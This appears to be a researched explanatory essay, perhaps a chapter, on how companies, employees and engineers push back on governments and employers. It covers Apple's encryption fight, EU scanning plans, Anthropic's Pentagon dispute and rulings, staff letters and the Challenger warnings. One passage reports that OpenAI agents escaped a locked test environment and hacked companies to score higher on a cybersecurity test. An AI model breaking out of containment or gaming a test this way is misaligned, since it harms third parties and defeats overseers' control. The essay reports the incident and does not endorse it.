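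CyberInsider reports that Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026. The complaint became public only because the tribunal had to notify two campaign groups with a similar case. One of them, Liberty (2026), announced the complaint on 4 August.

The British government has got part of what it wanted. Apple can again read many British customers' backups and stored photographs, so it can be made to hand them over, although iMessage remains encrypted end to end. Customers elsewhere kept the stronger protection. The American government's intervention probably did more to narrow the order than Apple's refusal, because in its second notice the British government dropped the worldwide reach that the Americans had objected to but still demanded British data.

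### Scanning messages in the European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to look for images of child sexual abuse. A company that cannot read messages in transit could comply only by scanning them on the sender's phone before encryption. In one common method, the app computes a short fingerprint of each image and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images.

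Supporters of scanning argue that abusers could otherwise avoid detection on encrypted services, and that the app needn't reveal anything about innocent pictures. Many cryptographers reply that whoever controls the list of images to flag could add other material, such as political leaflets. Even a low error rate would also produce many false reports at this scale. If a service carried ten billion images a day and the scanner wrongly flagged one in a million, it would report 10,000 innocent images every day.

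Apple had weakened the companies' case in August 2021 by announcing a scanner of this kind for photos being uploaded to iCloud. It abandoned the plan in December 2022 after security researchers protested, but officials could still point to a design by Apple's own engineers.

The encrypted messaging service Signal said it would leave the EU rather than scan messages. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt end-to-end encrypted services from scanning. The member states disagreed for three years. Germany refused to support compulsory scanning in October 2025, and the following month the governments agreed on a version that left scanning voluntary. With both the Parliament and the governments against it, compulsory scanning of encrypted messages had little chance of surviving the 2026 negotiations over a final text. Companies could still face pressure to scan, because the governments'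 version requires them to reduce the risk of abuse on their services.

### Anthropic's two limits

The AI company Anthropic refused a demand that the US government made as a customer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

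The limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or shut down a model once it was on the department's systems, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department knew about the limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

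In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, traded drafts by email for three months.

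On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Amodei's concerns understandable. He gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's demands. If Amodei refused, the department would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

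The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military up to six months to replace it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close".

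### Who should decide on military uses

The government mainly argued that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a lawful weapon. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can replace the head of a private company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. If every supplier of software, engines and ammunition could add its own moral conditions, commanders would have to check dozens of contracts before acting. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits have reason to share this objection, because the next company might refuse to let its product help defend an ally.

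The department also had practical worries. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to a limit if officials called for permission when they needed one. He also said an Anthropic executive had later questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but a commander could reasonably dislike being unsure whether the company would object.

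Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It defended the limit on weapons mainly as an engineering judgement that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision, even if the use was lawful. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

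The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that tries to control operations after a sale, but weaker against one that states its terms beforehand, since officials can buy elsewhere. Surveillance is a harder case for the government, because the officials who want to use a power also judge, often in secret, whether it is lawful. But even if the law is out of date, Congress has a better claim than Anthropic to fix it.

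### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes (Anthropic, 2026, brief to the appeal court). The statutes define the risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeal court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
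| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court thought drove the government | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | Exclusion in force; request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had suspended the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for speech. In his four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had warned of hidden "backdoors", but by August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. The government still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, which Michael had tied to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It argued that it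 would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the limits for two years and raised the designation only after the dispute became public. She confirmed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The second law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks, even if the company's intentions are good, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter a model already in military use. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the models and could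 supply new versions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, though Anthropic had later resolved them.

In Rozenshtein's terms, the majority feared that Anthropic would turn a contractual refusal into a technical one. Katsas wrote that restrictions built in by training might cause a defence system to "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being called a national security threat.

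*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) notes that the ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). On 18 November, the government replied that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

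Two days later the request was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

### Rival suppliers and their staff

The department had other suppliers ready, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to Michael, about 90 per cent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, the military's system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, had moved months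 earlier. The article also reports that Michael thought it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whoever made it.

Michael also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than both. He had led the fight with Anthropic and so had a strong motive to say this, but the speed of the change suggests that Claude was replaceable for most of this work.

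OpenAI says that its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound much like the limits the department had refused to accept from Anthropic. If the department accepted them from OpenAI because Anthropic had made the subject so prominent, then Anthropic had some influence. But the clauses may only restate what the department already considers unlawful, and so add no new restriction. Amodei took a similar view in a February internal memorandum that leaked, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

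Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeal court, in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Rozenshtein filed one too. In California, 38 people who worked on AI warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Lin quoted them in her ruling, but nothing suggests that their employers turned down any military work as a result.

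Anthropic kept some leverage through a model that was harder to replace. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate matter because of those abilities. But on 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits described in the California ruling.

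The company could afford the dispute. It had told the court that the full measures might cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but Lin's injunction prevented most of that loss. It had also gone public the day before Michael's interview, at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in.

### Why encryption was harder to undo

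Apple's customers want encryption, and the government that objects to it is usually not the buyer. When Apple turned encryption on by default, everyone who installed the update was protected at once. The FBI could not avoid it by choosing another supplier, because the phones it wanted to open belonged to other people. Anthropic's contract terms, by contrast, restricted its own customer, the defence department, which could avoid them by buying from another company. Like a research moratorium, a contract term can restrict a determined buyer only if everyone able to do the work insists on it.

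An AI company can also train its model to refuse certain tasks. That would limit only customers who kept using the model, and the D.C. Circuit has now given the defence department a legal reason to exclude it. Encryption has a different weakness, because a government with power over a market can get a company to remove a protection there, as Britain did. Customers can notice the missing feature, but people whose data an AI system analyses would probably never learn that their government had changed suppliers.

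A law passed by Congress would bind the department whichever model it bought. It would also meet the government's objection that unelected executives should not set the rules. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

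## Employees who refuse the work

Dario Amodei could turn down the US defence department because he ran Anthropic. A more junior engineer can withhold only their own labour, and one resignation rarely stops a project. Work on the atomic bomb continued after Joseph Rotblat left the project. So employees who want to change a company's plans usually have to threaten to leave together.

### The arithmetic of a threat to leave

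A threat like this works when losing the staff would cost the company more than giving way:

n × p × c > G

n is the number of people who threaten to leave, p is the chance that each of them means it, c is the employer's loss if one leaves, and G is its loss if it gives in.

Suppose that 40 engineers say they will leave unless their employer drops a contract. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that each engineer means it, and replacing one would cost $5 million. The expected loss is 40 × 0.3 × $5 million, or $60 million. If the contract is worth $50 million in profit, the company does better to drop it. Small changes can reverse the answer:

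| What changes | Expected loss from keeping the contract | Cost of dropping it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 million | $50 million | Drop it |
| Replacing an engineer costs only $500,000 | $6 million | $50 million | Keep it |
| The company fires four organisers, which frightens the other 36 (p = 10%) | $38 million | $50 million | Keep it |
| The company fires four organisers, which angers the other 36 (p = 50%) | $110 million | $50 million | Drop it |
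| A competitor offers all 40 a job (p = 90%) | $180 million | $50 million | Drop it |
| A rival supplier would also win $150 million of later contracts | $60 million | $200 million | Keep it |

Engineers can also change what their employer does without changing how anyone uses the technology, because the customer may buy it from a rival supplier.

The formula is crude, since losing 40 people from a team of 45 may end a project, while a large company might hardly notice 40 departures spread across its offices. Managers also worry that giving way once will encourage more demands. Because signing a letter carries little risk, they may assume that p is low until someone resigns.

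Leading AI researchers have an unusually high c. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* says a good one is worth tens of millions of dollars, and argues that a company would want to negotiate with a dozen of them even if the law didn't require it.

### Why nobody wants to sign first

Employees who object to the work have to find one another before managers can count them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why this is difficult in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will join in.

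Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second sees one rioter and joins, the third sees two and joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as one troublemaker among respectable citizens.

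Staff who see a petition with one name on it may likewise conclude that hardly anyone agrees. An organiser can get round this by collecting signatures in private. In Granovetter's second crowd, the organiser would only need to persuade one of the two people with a threshold of 2 to sign early. The other would then follow, then the person with a threshold of 3, and eventually everyone. The organiser could also promise to publish nothing until 100 people had signed. Each person could then sign without risking being the only one named, and even the most cautious would be willing to join a list with 99 others on it.

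This is why many letters are published only after hundreds of people have signed. If a letter comes out too early, managers learn that few employees have joined and whom to fire. In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees wrote an open letter supporting limits on military AI during Anthropic's dispute with the defence department. They said officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

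### The missile-defence pledge

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Two years later, physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell University independently drew up pledges not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments.

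An impressive number of people signed, but the government lost little by ignoring them. Most SDI money went to defence contractors and weapons laboratories, and the programme's science office said it had plenty of university applicants. Many signers were refusing grants they would never have sought, so c was close to zero.

The organisers also wanted to stop the programme from using their universities' prestige, and they may have had more success with this. With the pledge, they told Congress that a large part of the profession thought a reliable shield was not feasible, and Congress regularly gave SDI less than Reagan asked for. But Congress was also worried about the budget deficit and heard from other technical critics, so it is unclear how much the pledge contributed. The programme still received billions of dollars a year until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and cut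 back its aims after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Google and the Pentagon, 2018 to 2026

Google's staff were more successful in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. The law professor Kate Andrias describes in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* how they circulated an open letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. About 4,000 people signed the letter, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. Days later, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

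This cost Google little money. Internal emails put the contract at about $15 million, a little over an hour's revenue for its parent company, though managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google was also competing with other technology companies for machine-learning engineers, who could easily find work elsewhere. That October it decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications.

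The employees changed what Google did, but other contractors took over the work, and the military was still using Maven in 2026.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google still signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon, allowing "any lawful use" of its AI. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and several others accepted similar terms.

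The comparison with 2018 fits the formula, since far fewer people signed this time, more business was at stake, and rivals were ready to take it. The government had also just tried to cut Anthropic off from government contractors for refusing such terms, which made it riskier to give way to the staff. That May, Google DeepMind employees in Britain voted to unionise, a first at a frontier AI company. One of them told the *Guardian* that the expected Pentagon deal was a particular reason.

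### Dismissals over cloud contracts with Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some staff at both companies objected that Israel could use it for surveillance and military operations against Palestinians. On 16 April 2024, protesters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract, and it fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more the following week. It said they had disrupted its work, while the protest's organisers said some had only watched.

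Dismissing about 50 of its roughly 180,000 employees did Google little harm. The technology industry had been laying people off for more than a year, so the remaining employees had reason to be cautious. Google's staff were also more divided about Israel than they had been about drones, so the firings were less likely to set off a wider revolt.

Microsoft faced similar protests in 2025 and fired several employees who had disrupted company events or occupied its president's office. In August, the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The reporting showed a breach of Microsoft's terms of service, and in September the company cut off some services to the unit, crediting the reporting. The protesters had demanded action for more than a year without success, so the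 new evidence was probably decisive, though they had helped keep the subject in the news.

### The revolt at OpenAI

The most successful threat came from OpenAI employees who wanted their chief executive, Sam Altman, reinstated. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By 20 November, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might accept unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would leave.

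Nearly everything was in the employees' favour. Almost all of them had signed, Microsoft had promised to hire them, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. They also stood to gain financially if Altman returned, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Some later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and had little wish to work for Microsoft. If so, p was lower than it looked, but the board could not safely assume that the employees were bluffing.

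OpenAI had given its non-profit board the power to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and the staff overruled the board in five days. Whether or not the board's decision was right, the episode shows that employees won't necessarily use their leverage to make a company more cautious.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that work without constant supervision, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

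A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

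The letter was published with 1,134 signatures. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day and counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signers, 267, were anonymous. Willison reports that the total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by early August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a count that suggests about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Senior people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed at a much higher rate.

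The organisers had clearly thought about how to make the letter easy to sign. Thezvi notes that it separated preparing to slow down from slowing down and did not spell out the worst dangers, so people with quite different views could sign it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

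But a mild request is also easy for a company to endorse. Anthropic supported the letter, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

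The letter put little pressure on the companies because nobody threatened to leave, and some of the people who would have received such a threat had signed it. It was closer to a joint appeal from managers and staff to the government, which did not employ any of them.

### Coxon's resignation and staff organising

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". Coxon, 27, had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He thought that many OpenAI staff had not grasped the stakes. Anthropic understood the risks, he said, but felt compelled to race in case someone less careful got there first. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us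 All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he also called for possible "costly actions", such as a temporary ban on improving models.

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that about 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. Jon Benton, another Anthropic employee, had recently left with a similar complaint that AI companies were underinvesting in safety (Sharma, *From AI race to AI brakes*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

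In a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, a dozen employees of AI companies described meetings in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six people said that staff were urging top executives to pause development. One Anthropic employee, the report says, told colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Coxon had shown others that they could speak openly, and within days safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing so under their own names.

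The same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked people thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". Staff who stay can keep objecting and can still threaten to leave.

Astral Codex Ten argues that these workers should organise as a union, even an informal one. US labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, though not those who strike over unrelated matters. The law also excludes supervisors, which would leave out many of the July letter's best-known signers. (Whistleblowers have separate legal protections.)

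The essay's most ambitious idea is that employees of rival companies could agree to refuse the same dangerous work, so that managers at each company could stop worrying that a rival would do it first. According to the essay, agreements between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that unions lose their exemption when they join with employers to restrain trade. A staff agreement would therefore be safest legally if executives did not want it, but companies might then fight it.

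### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that they should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, but he did not want them to stop training. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to only the first of the essay's three steps, giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.

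Altman agreed within hours and promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. None of them announced how much their companies would slow down.

Competing companies can't easily agree to hold back a product. In June, Nicholas Felstead had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent AI labs from agreeing to pause. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

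On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. They argued that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cited the July letter as an early sign of coordination. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules.

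The letter is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since its only request was to the government. But the suit may make the next group of employees, and their employers' lawyers, more nervous about signing something jointly with competitors. Congress seems unlikely to remove the risk soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants investigations into AI, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

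### The government's response

President Trump at first rejected calls for regulation. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures:

- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
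- a committee of independent board members to receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems

The accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, according to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

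On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission helps enforce antitrust law, so its chairman is well placed to say what kinds of cooperation are legal. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) found that in November the federal centre that tests AI models had no permanent leader, a budget of only $10 million a year and a new informal duty to report to the White House, and that it had stopped publishing its research.

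Officials met the signers again on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures might make individual companies safer, but they are not the international effort to develop tools for pacing AI that more than 1,200 employees had requested.

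### What the staff caused and what the security incident caused

The two are hard to separate because the Hugging Face attack alarmed the staff as well as the executives. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. Coxon said the attack had added to his worries and had made agreements between American companies more feasible. The order of events and people's stated reasons still help to separate the two.

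| What happened | Evidence that the incident caused it | Evidence that staff caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in July | Altman said the incident forced it to | None public |
| Altman said in July that AI might need pacing | He linked it to the escaped models | He said it on the day of the letter, which OpenAI had helped write |
| Amodei called for a slowdown in September | He named it as one of his two reasons | Coxon had resigned four days earlier, and staff were pressing for a pause |
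| The US set up a voluntary review of new models in August | It began within weeks of the disclosure | It began within weeks of the letter |

The incident better explains OpenAI's pause. Neither cause fully explains the August review, because the government had started to intervene in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos. By late July the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models, according to Fortune (2026).

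Amodei's essay is the hardest to explain. His other reason was that AI was becoming able to improve itself, and on 4 June, before both the incident and the letter, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. By September the attack had been public for more than seven weeks, so it doesn't explain why he wrote that week. Coxon's resignation and the attention it received explain the timing better. But NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, and Amodei's essay may already have been in preparation. The staff probably led the executives to make their statements sooner and made it easier for rivals to agree in public, but there is less reason to think that they changed the executives' minds.

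It is also unclear whether employees influenced later decisions. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model on 28 September because internal tests had found that it did not meet safety standards. Nervous employees may have made managers take such results more seriously, but the results alone are enough to explain the decision.

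AI researchers have not yet tried, at least in public, a mass threat to quit like the one that restored Altman in 2023, and they may not be able to make a convincing one for much longer. Lovely argues that their power is near its peak because they are building systems meant to do their own jobs. If those systems succeed, a company could replace a departing researcher with more computing time.

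## Engineers overruled inside their own organisations

Most engineers who think a project is unsafe don't resign or sign an open letter. They tell a manager, who may tell a more senior one, and so on up to somebody who can stop the work. If a warning has to pass through k people in turn, and each passes it on intact with probability q, the chance that it arrives is

P(warning arrives) = q^k

If a warning must pass through four people, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on, it has about a 41 per cent chance of getting through. Adding a second, independent route with the same odds raises that chance to 65 per cent. A warning can be lost without anyone lying, because a manager may think the evidence too weak to pass on, or cut the doubts from a summary to shorten it. Both happened at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke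 up on 28 January 1986.

### O-rings and cold weather

Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in Utah and sent them to Florida in segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, had to keep the burning gas in. The pressure at ignition opened the joint slightly, and the rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold stiffens the rubber, so the rings fill the gap more slowly.

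In January 1985, after several unusually cold days in Florida, gas got past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later sorted all 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last by the temperature of the joints at launch:

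| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the dividing line after seeing the results.

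### How the warnings faded in 1985

A warning about the boosters had to go from Thiokol to the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, then to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston, and finally to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing on the cold January flight noted that low temperature had made gas leaks more likely. Headquarters received a one-page version that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature.

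That July, after worse damage on another flight, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, put a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew it existed. Thiokol's engineers were also struggling to get attention inside their own company. Roger Boisjoly warned the company's vice-president of engineering that a failure could kill the crew. In October, his colleague Bob Ebeling began a report on the stalled repair work with the word "HELP!"

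In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing the joint problem, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system showed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

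Some of the evidence did reach NASA headquarters. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall presented a detailed history of the damage there, but also said it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the history should have led to a repair before the next flight.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit, around −5°C, for about 11 hours. Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative in Florida, told him that the launch temperature should be an engineering decision, not a management one. In a first call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m., the engineers wanted to delay the launch until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood of Marshall suggested alerting Aldrich, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it.

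A second teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the colder flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked.

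Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnie Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

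Lund explained afterwards, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening the engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters weren't. The data were inconclusive, which was enough to delay the launch under the usual standard but not under the reversed one.

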